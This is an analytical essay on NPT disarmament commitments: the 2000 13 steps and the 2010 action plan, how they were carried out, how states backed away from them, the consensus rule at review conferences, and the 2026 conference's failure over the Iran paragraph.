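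Rolling terms would have let parties keep threatening to end the treaty, but the strength of that threat would have depended on the voting rule. Under Indonesia's proposal, 96 of today's 191 parties would have had to vote against renewal to end the treaty. That was very unlikely, so the proposal posed little risk to the treaty but also put limited pressure on the nuclear-weapon states. Malaysia itself told the conference that the scheme would in effect have provided indefinite extension. Its main benefit would have been a fixed date on which the nuclear-weapon states had to defend their record before a vote.

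If renewal had required a positive vote, the treaty would have ended unless 96 parties voted to keep it. Du Preez suspects that governments could not have agreed on another term at the 2022 conference. This may be too pessimistic, because renewal would have needed only a majority, whereas the conference failed to reach consensus. Perhaps the greater danger was that the treaty could have expired by accident. Unless the drafters had provided for a delay, the second 25-year term would have run out in 2020, two years before the delayed review conference met. In calmer times, governments whose votes were in doubt could have asked for concessions unrelated to disarmament.

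Automatic renewal would therefore have been a reasonable alternative to permanence, with a small risk and a modest gain in accountability. Requiring a positive vote for each renewal would have given the non-nuclear-weapon states more leverage, but it would also have put their own security at risk.

Because the treaty no longer has an expiry date, these states rely more on what the nuclear powers are willing to put in writing. In 1995 China's delegate said that nobody should interpret the extension as "perpetuating the prerogative of the nuclear-weapon States to possess nuclear weapons". The first draft at the 2026 review conference contained much the same principle, that indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession. The United Nations reported that the principle was gone by the fourth draft. The deletion did not change any state's obligations, but the president presumably expected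 at least one government to reject the principle, even though China, a nuclear-weapon state, had volunteered it in 1995.

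## The NPT disarmament plans of 2000 and 2010 and what became of them

The nuclear-weapon states made their most detailed disarmament promises in two action plans, numbered lists of steps that NPT review conferences adopted in 2000 and 2010. Article VI obliges governments to negotiate in good faith, and a government can point to almost any talks as proof that it does. A list of specific steps makes that claim easier to test. When the US Senate rejected the test-ban treaty in October 1999, American diplomats could say that Article VI does not require a state to join any particular treaty. Seven months later the United States agreed to the 2000 list, whose first step was to bring that treaty into force.

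The plans are political commitments, but other governments can ask about each step by number at every meeting.

### How seven states obtained the 13 steps

When the 2000 conference opened, agreement looked unlikely. India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons in 1998, the preparatory meetings had produced no substantive recommendations, and American plans for missile defence worried Russia and China. *The 2000 NPT Review Conference* (Johnson, 2000) describes how the delegates reached agreement anyway.

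The pressure came mainly from the New Agenda Coalition, a group of seven non-nuclear-weapon states (Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa and Sweden) that formed in June 1998. Its minimum demand was an "unequivocal undertaking" by the five nuclear-weapon states to eliminate their arsenals. The idea came from the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion. Most of the practical steps came from the Canberra Commission, an Australian-convened expert panel that also reported in 1996.

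South Africa had proposed a separate body to discuss only disarmament steps. The United States, France and Russia had resisted this, but the conference president, Abdallah Baali of Algeria, won their agreement just before the opening. An early draft from the new body included the coalition's full demand, which also called for "an accelerated process of negotiations" between 2000 and 2005. The nuclear-weapon states objected to much of it, and by the end of the third week the talks had stalled.

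The five nuclear-weapon states and the seven members of the New Agenda Coalition then met privately outside the United Nations, with a Norwegian diplomat as moderator. Johnson understands that the United States asked for these talks because it did not want another conference to deadlock over disarmament. By the Wednesday of the final week, four disputes remained. Britain, China and the United States would accept the undertaking to eliminate nuclear arsenals, but France and Russia would not. Russia was willing to address short-range weapons only as part of "strategic stability". China opposed the wording on transparency, and France disliked a passage that drew all five nuclear-weapon states into the disarmament process.

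Baali made the twelve governments show their draft to the other delegations and warned that they would have to explain any remaining disagreement in front of the conference. Germany and Japan were angry that the nuclear powers had bargained with the coalition and left out their own allies. But the exposure led the holdouts to accept the text. Russia had arrived to applause for ratifying the test ban and START II, a treaty with the United States on long-range weapons, and did not want to be blamed for a failure. It agreed on Thursday, France followed, and China gave way a day later.

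The other negotiators had agreed to Russia's request that the introduction to the steps mention strategic stability, but a typing error left the phrase out of the copy that delegates received, and Russia accepted that copy. As a result, in the NPT Review Conference's *Final Document* (2000), a condition about stability and "undiminished security for all" applies only to step 9.

| Step | What the parties agreed | Who was to act |
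|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bring the test-ban treaty into force early | States that had not ratified it |
| 2 | No nuclear explosions until then | All states |
| 3 | Negotiate a verifiable ban on producing fissile material for weapons, with the aim of finishing in five years | Conference on Disarmament |
| 4 | Set up a body to deal with nuclear disarmament | Conference on Disarmament |
| 5 | Apply the principle of irreversibility to disarmament and arms reductions | Not specified |
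| 6 | An unequivocal undertaking to eliminate nuclear arsenals | The five |
| 7 | Bring START II into force, conclude START III, and preserve and strengthen the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | United States and Russia |
| 8 | Complete a joint project on verification, the Trilateral Initiative | United States, Russia and the IAEA |
| 9 | Cut arsenals unilaterally, disclose more, reduce short-range weapons, lower alert levels, give nuclear weapons a smaller role and involve all five states | The five |
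| 10 | Put surplus military fissile material under international verification | The five |
| 11 | Reaffirm general and complete disarmament as the final objective | All states |
| 12 | Report regularly on Article VI | All parties |
| 13 | Develop better ways to verify disarmament | Not specified |

Only step 3 has a target date, and meeting it depended on the deadlocked Conference on Disarmament. The agreed text left out the coalition's period for accelerated negotiations. An unnamed American official soon told the *New York Times* that the agreement was not a significant shift in policy. Geoff Hoon, the British defence secretary, noted that the agreement had no timetable and said that it depended on every other nuclear-weapon state taking action too. Hoon was right about the timetable, but nothing in step 6 allows one nuclear-weapon state to wait for the other four.

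### The 64 actions of 2010

The parties failed to agree on anything of substance in 2005. Meyer (2011), in *The 2010 NPT Review Conference*, notes that the 2010 conference was the first in a decade to adopt a substantive final document. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2016) attributes the document's stronger disarmament section largely to the change in American policy under President Barack Obama. It also points out that only the forward-looking part, which contains the 64 actions, had consensus support. The review of the previous years reflected the conference president's views, so a government can disown a paragraph of it more easily than one of the actions.

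The NPT Review Conference's *Final Document* (2010) contains 22 actions on disarmament, 24 on non-proliferation and 18 on nuclear energy. It also reaffirms the unequivocal undertaking and the "continued validity" of the 2000 steps. In ten of the disarmament actions, governments "commit" or "undertake" to act. Seven only encourage action, and three concern what the Conference on Disarmament should do. Of the other two, one is a statement that cooperation is important, and the other is that parties "should" report regularly.

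A few of the 22 combine a named actor with something that outsiders can check:

- Action 4 commits Russia and the United States to seek the early entry into force of New START, the arms reduction treaty they had signed that April.
- Action 5 calls on the five to report in 2014 on their disarmament efforts, and says that the 2015 conference will take stock and consider the next steps.
- Action 10 commits the five to ratify the test ban "with all expediency".
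- Action 12 commits states that have already ratified the test ban to report on progress at a conference in 2011.
- Action 21 encourages the five to agree on a standard reporting form and invites the UN Secretary-General to make their information public.

Actions 7 and 15 also invite the Secretary-General to hold a high-level meeting in September 2010 on the deadlocked Conference on Disarmament. The 22 actions therefore set dates only for meetings and reports, not for reductions in weapons. Governments mostly kept to these dates. The high-level meeting took place, and the five nuclear-weapon states submitted their reports in 2014. The 2015 conference ended without a final document and so agreed on no next steps.

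### What the monitors counted

Two research teams published assessments of the plan shortly before the 2015 conference. *The NPT Action Plan* (Gandenberger, Irsten and Acheson 2015) rated each action red for no concrete progress, yellow for some effort but not enough, or green if states were carrying it out.

| Part of the plan | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disarmament | 11 | 6 | 5 |
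| Non-proliferation | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Nuclear energy | 1 | 6 | 11 |

The count favours easy actions because it weights all actions equally, so a recommendation on disarmament education counts as much as ratifying a treaty. States received credit for actions 12 to 14, for example, which mostly called for supporters of the test ban to keep promoting it and to help build its monitoring network. The non-proliferation actions also did well partly because, as the monitors acknowledge, they mainly called for governments to continue what they were doing.

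The monitors were also strict at times. They did not count Action 3, on further efforts to reduce nuclear weapons, as implemented, although the world total was falling. Most of the cuts, they argued, affected warheads in storage or already out of operation, and all five nuclear-weapon states were modernising their forces. A nuclear-weapon state could reasonably reply that Action 3 calls for "further efforts" and does not mention modernisation. The monitors relied on public sources and worked for Reaching Critical Will, which was campaigning for a treaty to ban nuclear weapons. They complained that the plan had no clear benchmarks and that no official body was responsible for checking its implementation.

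The other team's *2015 NPT Monitoring Report* (Mukhatzhanova, 2015) used no colours but reached a similar conclusion. It judged overall progress on disarmament "very limited" and found that the role of nuclear weapons in military thinking had stayed largely the same. The best results were in reporting. Because the two assessments agree, the poor result for disarmament is unlikely to come only from the campaigners' choice of method.

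### Six promises in December 2026

| Promise | Where the parties made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bring the test ban into force | Step 1, Action 10 | Not done |
| Negotiate a fissile material ban | Step 3, Action 15 | Not started |
| Preserve the ABM Treaty | Step 7 | Failed in 2002 |
| Make reductions irreversible | Step 5, Action 2 | Partly done, now weakening |
| Give nuclear weapons a smaller role | Step 9, Action 5 | Reversed |
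| Report regularly | Step 12, Actions 5, 20 and 21 | Partly done, with less disclosure by some states |

When the parties adopted the 13 steps, the test ban needed 16 more ratifications to take effect. It now needs nine, but none of this progress came from the nuclear-weapon states. Britain and France had ratified before the 2000 conference, and Russia ratified soon after it but has since withdrawn. The five have a better record on their promise not to test. When the 2026 review conference met, none of them had announced a nuclear explosion since 1996, although the Arms Control Association's *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026) records that the United States had accused China of a prohibited test.

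The nearest thing to progress on fissile material was a group of experts from 25 states, which met in 2014 and 2015 to discuss what a treaty might contain but had no mandate to negotiate one.

The ABM Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, so that neither side would need to keep adding missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. The United States announced in December 2001 that it would leave, and the treaty ended the following June. Russia then declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which had never taken effect, and the two governments never concluded START III. Every part of step 7 had failed within about two years, though later treaties achieved some of the reductions it was meant to produce.

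Irreversibility is easiest to judge for material that states have physically changed. By 2005 the United States had converted about 60 tons of highly enriched uranium into reactor fuel, according to an official list that Scoop, a New Zealand news site, published. By contrast, a government can put stored warheads back on missiles. The Arms Control Association reports estimates that the United States and Russia could each add hundreds of warheads to the missiles and bombers they already deploy.

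It also accuses France of violating the principle of irreversibility by deciding to enlarge its arsenal. The charge is fair, because France had made cuts and is now undoing them. It applies less well to China, which had no comparable cuts to reverse, but China's build-up is hard to reconcile with Action 3, which commits all five nuclear-weapon states to further efforts to reduce their weapons.

The role of nuclear weapons has grown since Mukhatzhanova's assessment. Kristensen and Korda (2026) report in *World nuclear forces* that Russia's 2024 doctrine seems to widen the circumstances in which Russia could use them. In 2025 Britain announced it would buy aircraft able to carry American nuclear bombs, which would give its air force a nuclear role for the first time since 1998. France has offered nuclear cooperation to eight European partners, according to Sethi and Samudra (2026). Between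 2,100 and 2,200 warheads remain on high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian.

Reporting improved somewhat before it declined. The 2014 reports of the five nuclear-weapon states followed a common form, but Mukhatzhanova found that most of the information was already public. The United States disclosed its stockpile size, while China described its doctrine at length and gave no figures for its weapons. Non-nuclear-weapon states such as Sweden and Slovenia reported under the 2010 plan for the 2022 conference, as Reaching Critical Will's *National reports submitted to the 2022 NPT Review Conference* shows. But Britain decided in 2021 to stop publishing the number of its warheads, and France did the same in March 2026.

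### The end of New START

New START was the clearest success of the 2010 plan. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and provided for inspections and regular data exchanges. It took effect in February 2011, which fulfilled the two governments' commitment under Action 4, but they never agreed on the deeper cuts that the same action encouraged. They extended the treaty once, in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

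Russia had offered to respect the limits for one more year. At the review conference that spring, Russia and China urged Washington to consider the offer. The American delegation said it had proposed talks among several nuclear powers and focused attention on China's build-up. Kimball calls the American proposal vague and doubts that five states with such different forces could easily negotiate. He suggests all five first freeze the number of their long-range launchers. A freeze would be simpler than a new treaty, but China might object to being held at its present level while it is still expanding.

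The treaty's expiry also ended the official figures it had required, so outsiders now depend more on estimates. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) puts the world total at 12,187 warheads in January 2026, including those of the four nuclear-armed states outside the NPT's group of five. In 2000 some delegates wanted the final document to mention that more than 35,000 remained. The total has since fallen by about two-thirds. This is a large achievement even if many of the warheads had already left service, because retired warheads can sometimes be returned to missiles until they are dismantled.

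The world total is now falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads, and they are doing so more slowly. Stockpiles available for military use stood at about 9,745 warheads, roughly 130 more than SIPRI had estimated a year earlier. Part of that increase reflects better information about Russia rather than weapons added during the year. China's stockpile went from about 600 warheads to 620. Britain has raised its stockpile ceiling from 225 to 260, and President Emmanuel Macron has ordered an increase in France's stockpile. SIPRI expects the world total to start rising in the coming years.

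Russia and the United States still hold about 83 per cent of the usable warheads. If China passed 1,000 warheads by 2030, it would have about a quarter as many as either of them has now. China's growth is a reason for the United States to want it in future talks, but it hardly explains why the United States and Russia could not keep their own limits for another year.

### Three ways of backing away from a promise

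Diplomats and campaigners often describe this record as backsliding. The word covers three kinds of conduct that call for different responses:

- Non-performance, where a government accepts that a commitment stands but does not carry it out.
- Open repudiation, where a government announces that it no longer accepts the commitment.
- Reinterpretation, where a government claims to keep the commitment but gives it a meaning that demands less.

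Other governments can ask a state that has not carried out a commitment when it intends to act, and they can dispute the position of a state that openly repudiates one. Reinterpretation can be harder to notice because the wording may stay the same in every document. Non-performance also varies in seriousness. The United States has never ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, whereas Russia ratified it and later withdrew its ratification, reversing a step that other states had already counted as progress.

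By 2005 the United States had done all three. It had not ratified the test ban. In 2002 and 2003 its diplomats told the preparatory meetings that it no longer supported all 13 steps, because it opposed the test ban and had left the ABM Treaty. It also said that it favoured immediate negotiations on fissile material, so it could claim to support step 3, but it wanted a treaty "without verification" and the step calls for one that is "effectively verifiable".

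The United States based its defence on Article VI itself. Stephen Rademaker, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, devoted a February 2005 speech to the subject, *U.S. Compliance With Article VI of the NPT* (Rademaker, 2005). In Arms Control Today's *Interview with Assistant Secretary of State Stephen Rademaker*, the interviewer pointed out that a UN panel had listed the renunciation of the 13 steps among "recent reversals", and Rademaker disputed the criticism. The U.S. Department of State's *2005 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) Review Conference* (2005) instead describes the danger of violations by Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya.

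Washington had made real progress by removing 174 tons of highly enriched uranium and 52 tons of plutonium from further use in warheads, which is close to what step 10 asks for. But in 2000 it had also agreed to the test ban, and removing this material did not fulfil that commitment. About two-thirds of the speakers in the opening debate in 2005 called for more effective progress on the 13 steps, according to Disarmament Diplomacy.

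The American position also affected what other governments were willing to agree to. A European official told Arms Control Today that states that no longer accepted the whole 2000 document "undermine the value of any [NPT] final document". An Arms Control Association editorial argued that Washington's stance destroyed the chance of agreement on Western proposals for tougher monitoring and stricter rules on leaving the treaty. Those proposals might have failed anyway, because the conference had other problems, but Egypt would understandably hesitate to accept new duties from a government that was abandoning its earlier commitments.

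China had done something similar at the 2000 conference. It opposed a paragraph reaffirming the 1995 principle that buyers of nuclear exports should accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. China argued that the treaty mentions only "safeguards", so its text overrode the 1995 wording. This was open repudiation, but on a narrower point, and China had expressed reservations about the principle from the start, whereas the United States had accepted the 13 steps in 2000 and then changed its policy under a new president before the 2005 conference.

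Russia tried to change the meaning of the central promise at the 2026 conference. Sethi and Samudra, who compared the conference's four drafts, report that Russia reworded "total elimination" as "ultimate and complete elimination". Adding "ultimate" makes elimination sound like a distant ideal. France had wanted a similar change in 2000, preferring a commitment to the "ultimate goal" of disarmament, but the New Agenda Coalition refused. By deciding to allow larger arsenals, France and Britain have reversed course in practice, but neither appears to have rejected the 2000 steps as openly as the United States once did.

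The five also acted together in 2026, when, Kimball reports, they removed every passage that would have committed them to begin disarmament negotiations, or even to hold discussions urgently. The last draft called only for "constructive dialogue". According to Massachusetts Peace Action's *Our World Needs A Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty More Than Ever* (2026), many non-nuclear-weapon states complained that the draft retreated from past commitments, even though it also declared them valid. Their complaint was reasonable. If the conference had adopted the draft, it would have reaffirmed the old commitments, but a nuclear-weapon state could have cited the call for dialogue as evidence that states now expected little.

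*A Broken Bargain* (2026), by the British research group BASIC, describes a broader reinterpretation, in which governments increasingly treat the treaty's linked obligations as separate. Under this reading, a nuclear-weapon state can insist on strict inspections in other countries without first explaining its own disarmament record.

### Do old promises still hold?

Many non-nuclear-weapon states and disarmament groups maintain that the commitments of 1995, 2000 and 2010 last until governments fulfil them. After the 2005 conference failed, the Acronym Institute argued that the earlier agreements remained the benchmarks for measuring progress until the parties had fully implemented the treaty. None of the texts has an expiry date, and in 2010 every party, including the United States, accepted the "continued validity" of the 2000 steps. Non-nuclear-weapon states also accepted a permanent treaty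 and stronger inspections partly in return for these commitments. If each nuclear power can decide alone when its promises end, other governments have little reason to make concessions in return for new ones.

The most persuasive argument on this side is that a government that helps cause an arms race should not be able to use it as an excuse for abandoning disarmament. The nuclear-weapon states themselves made many of the choices they now cite against one another, such as the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and China's build-up.

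The opposing view is that a political commitment depends on the circumstances in which governments made it. In 2000 Russia and the United States were still expected to conclude START III, and China's arsenal was much smaller. When Russia's ambassador accepted the steps, he said his country could not take risks in disarmament without strategic stability. Late in the conference, when a separate dispute threatened the final document, some delegates asked whether the five nuclear-weapon states would issue the disarmament text as their own statement if the conference failed. France, Russia and China refused because they saw the text as part of a wider political balance.

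Defenders of this view can also point out that states may leave even binding treaties. The ABM Treaty allowed withdrawal on six months' notice, and the NPT allows it on three months' notice. It would be strange if a promise with no legal force were harder to escape than a treaty. Governments that expected every conference text to bind them politically for decades would also promise less in future.

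The comparison with treaties is sound, but it doesn't fully support its defenders' case. A state leaving a treaty has to give notice, and one leaving the NPT must also explain which events have endangered its supreme interests. By the same standard, a state that wants to drop a disarmament commitment should say which one, give its reasons and expect others to reconsider what they gave in return. It should not keep declaring the commitment valid while acting as though it had lapsed. The American diplomats of 2002 were more straightforward about this than a government that reaffirms irreversibility while enlarging its arsenal.

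The wording of the steps resolves part of the dispute. Step 1 calls for ratification of the test ban "without delay and without conditions", so a worse security climate does not excuse a state that has not ratified. Steps 6 and 12, on elimination and reporting, contain no security condition either. Step 9 does, and a nuclear-weapon state can reasonably cite it to justify slower reductions or less disclosure. But the condition is undiminished security "for all", which includes the neighbours of an expanding nuclear power. If the typist had included Russia's phrase in the introduction, all 13 steps would have been open to the same argument.

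Step 7 shows that a commitment can become impossible to carry out. It called for preserving the ABM Treaty, which had ended eight years before the parties reaffirmed the 2000 steps, so "continued validity" cannot mean that the United States and Russia still had to preserve it. It can mean that they should still seek agreed limits on their long-range weapons, which was the purpose of the step. Poor relations make such limits harder to negotiate, but the United States and the Soviet Union agreed the first ones in 1972, during the Cold War.

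## Consensus and why NPT conferences fail to reach it

The NPT's parties have agreed on no new disarmament steps since 2010, because the three review conferences since then, in 2015, 2022 and 2026, all ended without an agreed document on substance. Each time, one or a few governments refused wording that most of the others could accept, and under the consensus rule their refusal blocked the whole document.

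### Consensus, unanimity and voting

Consensus requires only that no party objects to a text, while unanimity requires every party to support it. Rauf (2021), in *Organisational matters relating to the postponed Tenth (2020) NPT Review Conference*, notes that the rules of procedure have called for consensus since 1975 without defining it. Rauf, a former IAEA official who attended every NPT meeting from 1987 to 2019, infers its meaning from how the conferences have worked.

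The rules also allow votes, and elections and procedural matters need only a simple majority. The United States therefore could not block Iran's election as one of the 34 vice-presidents in 2026, although it objected at length on the first day. Four governments dissociated themselves on the record from Iran's election.

Rule 28 sets stricter requirements for decisions on matters of substance, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Delegates must first exhaust all efforts to reach consensus. If someone still wants a vote, the president defers it for 48 hours and keeps trying for agreement. A text then passes if it wins two-thirds of the votes cast and the votes in favour make up a majority of the states taking part. Abstentions do not count as votes cast. With about 130 states taking part in 2026, a text would have needed 87 votes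 if all of them had voted, but 66 would have been enough if no more than 33 states had voted against and the rest had abstained.

No NPT review conference has adopted a final document by vote. The nuclear-weapon states have a clear reason to avoid voting, because they would lose on disarmament. Rauf counts more than 115 non-aligned parties, which would need only about a dozen allies to reach two-thirds of the full membership. Even a nuclear power that could win a particular vote, as the United States probably could have against Russia in 2022, would help set a precedent that others could use against it later.

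The other parties also have a reason to keep consensus, since a text adopted over an objection could not serve as an agreed interpretation. The outvoted government would usually be the one whose conduct the majority wanted to change, and it could reject the text. A United Nations summary record shows that in May 2025 the parties agreed to use the same rules again for the 2026 conference.

### The record since 1975

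In the table below, a conference is a failure if the parties adopted no substantive text. Procedural reports and dates for the next meeting do not count as substantive. The borderline cases are conferences where the parties made important decisions but did not agree on a review of the treaty.

| Treaty | Year | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | 1975 | Final declaration | Success |
| NPT | 1980 | No agreed text | Failure |
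| NPT | 1985 | Final declaration, which records differing views on some points | Success |
| NPT | 1990 | No agreed text | Failure |
| NPT | 1995 | Permanent extension, two other decisions and a resolution, but no final declaration | Borderline |
| NPT | 2000 | Final document with 13 steps | Success |
| NPT | 2005 | No agreed text | Failure |
| NPT | 2010 | 64 agreed actions, with a review section on the president's authority | Success |
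| NPT | 2015 | No agreed text | Failure |
| NPT | 2022 | No agreed text | Failure |
| NPT | 2026 | No agreed text | Failure |
| BWC | 1980 | Final declaration | Success |
| BWC | 1986 | Final declaration | Success |
| BWC | 1991 | Final declaration | Success |
| BWC | 1996 | Final declaration | Success |
| BWC | 2001–02 | Programme of annual meetings, but no declaration | Borderline |
| BWC | 2006 | Final declaration | Success |
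| BWC | 2011 | Final declaration | Success |
| BWC | 2016 | Final declaration | Success |
| BWC | 2022 | Decisions on future work, but no declaration | Borderline |

Six of the eleven NPT review conferences failed, but none of the nine BWC conferences did. If success required an agreed review of how the parties had carried out the whole treaty, the three borderline cases would also count as failures. So would the 2010 NPT conference, where only the actions had consensus support. The totals would then be eight failures for the NPT and two for the BWC.

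Whether the 1995 conference succeeded depends on the standard used to judge it. The delegates could not agree on a review of the treaty, but they did agree to extend it indefinitely, which was the most consequential decision in its history.

Review conferences for both treaties work by consensus, so the consensus rule alone cannot explain why NPT conferences fail more often. One likely reason is that the NPT gives nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states different duties, and each group uses the conference to press the other. BWC parties also have a practical reason to agree on something, because their Implementation Support Unit would close without a new mandate.

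### Three earlier breakdowns

In 2005 delegates spent much of the four-week conference arguing about the agenda, including whether it should refer to the disarmament commitments of 2000, which the United States no longer fully supported. They had little time left for substance and never came close to agreeing on a text.

The 2015 conference failed over a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. Egypt and other Arab states wanted the UN Secretary-General to convene a conference on the zone by March 2016. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada rejected this, and Rose Gottemoeller, the American under secretary of state for arms control, called the timetable unrealistic, according to Physics Today's *Nonproliferation treaty talks end in acrimony* (2015). According to the United Nations' report on the closing session, Canada complained that delegates had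 received the text at 2 a.m. and that it sought to impose an outcome on everyone, including Israel. The three states thus refused the final document partly to protect the interests of Israel, which is not a party to the treaty.

In 2022 Russia alone blocked agreement. It objected to references to Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which Russian troops had occupied earlier that year.

### The drafts of 2026

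In 2022, delegates saw no full draft until the final week. Do Hung Viet, the president of the 2026 conference, tried to avoid another last-minute rush by circulating a "Draft Zero" on 6 May, in the second week. He issued revisions on 13, 17 and 21 May and a final version at midnight at the start of 22 May, the last day. Viet spoke of four versions, apparently leaving out Draft Zero, while *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) counts five.

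The drafts were also much shorter than usual. In *The Clock Ticks Down*, a report from New York, Elbahtimy (2026) counts 107 paragraphs in Draft Zero, against 289 in the draft that failed in 2022. Viet wanted the three Main Committees to refine this text, but delegations submitted many amendments restating their national positions, and each committee ended with a purely procedural report. On Monday 18 May, Viet asked the full conference for comments paragraph by paragraph. After two sessions, the delegates had not finished the preamble, probably the easiest part.

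Elbahtimy explains why discussing one paragraph at a time does not work. Each government cares a great deal about a few issues and much less about the rest, so agreement depends on trading one issue against another, which delegates cannot do when they take each paragraph separately. Viet continued the talks in private from Tuesday.

The third revision cut the text to 52 paragraphs. Viet mostly resolved disputes by removing the disputed passages. *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026) analyses this revision in detail.

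| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final draft |
|---|---|---|
| American and Russian arsenals | Asked both countries to keep to the limits in New START | Nothing |
| Risk of nuclear war | Asked for the lowest feasible alert levels and for data exchanges | Dialogue and voluntary measures |
| American nuclear weapons in allied countries | Noted the continuing discussion of such arrangements | Nothing |
| North Korea | Called for a Korean peninsula without nuclear weapons | Nothing |
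| Zaporizhzhia | Recalled the IAEA's five principles for protecting the plant | General wording on nuclear plants in war zones |
| Nuclear test ban | Supported its entry into force | Still asked the nuclear-weapon states to ratify it |
| Iran | Covered both its safeguards breaches and the attacks on its nuclear sites | One paragraph in brackets, without the attacks |

Removing the reference to New START helped Washington, which no longer considered talks with Russia alone relevant. The last two deletions, on Korea and Ukraine, apparently satisfied Russian objections, according to Flatoff and Kimball, but angered South Korea, Japan and several European states. The non-nuclear-weapon states won on one point, keeping the passage on the test ban despite American opposition.

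### The sentence on Iran

The IAEA's Board of Governors had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. In June 2025 the United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear facilities that were under IAEA safeguards. They began a second campaign on 28 February 2026, two months before the conference opened.

The second revision supported a diplomatic solution and called for cooperation over undeclared nuclear material. The third used tougher language. In the final draft, Viet put the whole paragraph in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark text they have not agreed on. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reproduces the paragraph, which expressed serious concern about unresolved breaches of safeguards agreements and ended by emphasising that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons".

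Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the American delegation insisted on naming Iran. Iran rejected this and also objected that earlier wording condemning the attacks had been dropped.

The sentence would have added little legally, because Article II already forbids Iran to acquire nuclear weapons. Iran still had grounds to object. After Viet dropped North Korea from the text, Iran would have been the only country the document singled out in this way. "Never" could also suggest that Iran, unlike other parties, would remain bound even if it used the treaty's withdrawal clause. But a conference that reviews compliance with safeguards can hardly ignore a formal finding by the IAEA's Board, and many governments besides the United States wanted to mention it. A paragraph covering both the breaches and the bombing would have been the fairest record of events, but neither Iran nor the United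 States would accept the half about its own conduct.

### The last day

On the morning of 22 May, the delegates settled the remaining procedure in twelve minutes. They decided to hold the next review conference in New York in 2031, after preparatory meetings in 2028, 2029 and 2030, according to the United Nations' *(16th meeting) Review Conference of the Parties* (2026), an automatic transcript. Viet then said that the final draft would not reach consensus, and suspended the meeting for more talks.

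Viet, the conference president, recalled in The World & Vietnam Report's *Ambassador Do Hung Viet highlights Vietnam's contributions at 11th NPT Review Conference* that his team made nearly twenty contacts with delegations that day. They considered presenting one of two versions of the text, but one side would certainly have rejected the first and the other side the second. The interview does not name the two sides, but they were clearly Iran and the United States. Viet chose neither version and withheld the text.

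Normally the president submits the final version to the full conference on the last day, according to VCDNP (2023), a research centre in Vienna. This gives the president some leverage, because a government that objects has to do so in front of everyone. In 2000 this threat helped persuade France, Russia and China to accept the 13 steps. It would probably have worked less well in 2026, because the United States had recently attacked Iran and neither government had much reason to be embarrassed at home about refusing the other's wording. Viet wanted to stay neutral and to spare the conference public accusations. Some delegations were grateful for this, according to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 9* (2026). But no government had to state its objection formally, so each could give its own account of who was to blame.

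The American proposal to adopt the seven paragraphs on reforming the review process separately then failed. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) lists Iran, Russia and China among its opponents. China called the proposal a selective approach to a single package. This objection follows from the usual rule that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed, since a government may have accepted the paragraphs on reform in return for something elsewhere in the text. But Viet could arguably have treated the proposal as procedural. Under Rule 28, the president decides which matters are procedural, subject to appeal, and a simple majority would then have been enough to adopt it.

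### Three governments explain the failure

The American delegate said that the United States had been ready to join consensus on the final draft and that Iran had held the other parties hostage. The draft contained the sentence Washington wanted, so accepting it was less of a concession than it might seem. Iran's delegate replied that two nuclear-armed countries had attacked Iran and were now using the conference to distort the facts.

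Russia regretted that Viet had not put the text forward, and accused a large group of delegations of coming to New York only to settle political scores. In a later interview with the newspaper *Kommersant*, Russia's chief delegate, Andrei Belousov, pointed to the actions of Israel and the United States (Chernenko 2026, *Уже в течение первых недель выявились острые, а порой неразрешимые противоречия*). Russia could easily support the final draft, which no longer mentioned North Korea or Zaporizhzhia.

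All three accounts are self-serving, but together with Viet's they support the conclusion that most governments would probably have let the final draft pass, and that the dispute over Iran prevented its adoption.

### One dispute or a deeper split?

In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) blames the failure to reach consensus on deadlock over a single regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022. Goodman concludes that review conferences cannot ignore such issues but should not focus on them. Elbahtimy thinks that many other unresolved differences could have blocked the text. By the end, many of the treaty's traditional supporters no longer cared much whether the text passed. In *The Bomb Wins Again*, Rauf (2026) calls Iran a "proximate cause, not the real problem", and blames the nuclear-weapon states' refusal to disarm.

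Regional disputes do not fully explain the failures, because the parties do no better when no such dispute dominates. In 1995 they failed to agree on a final declaration mainly because of disarmament, and in 2005 the dispute over the agenda was partly about the status of earlier disarmament promises. The preparatory meetings are better evidence, because there are more of them and no single regional crisis lasted through all the years they cover. According to Rauf's 2021 paper, none of those held between 1997 and 2019 produced an agreed substantive report or recommendations, and the preparatory committee failed again before the 2026 conference.

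However, a split over disarmament does not always prevent agreement. The 2000 and 2010 conferences succeeded despite such a split. Regional crises do not always prevent agreement either. Chatham House notes that before the 1985 conference, Israel had destroyed a safeguarded reactor in Iraq and nuclear arsenals were near their Cold War peak. The United States and the Soviet Union still worked together to reach consensus because both wanted to strengthen the treaty.

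The dispute over Iran explains why the parties adopted no document in 2026. The draft was already very weak because of the split over disarmament, as the five nuclear-weapon states had removed any commitment to begin negotiations. If Iran and the United States had agreed on a sentence, the conference would probably have succeeded by the table's standard without bringing disarmament any closer.

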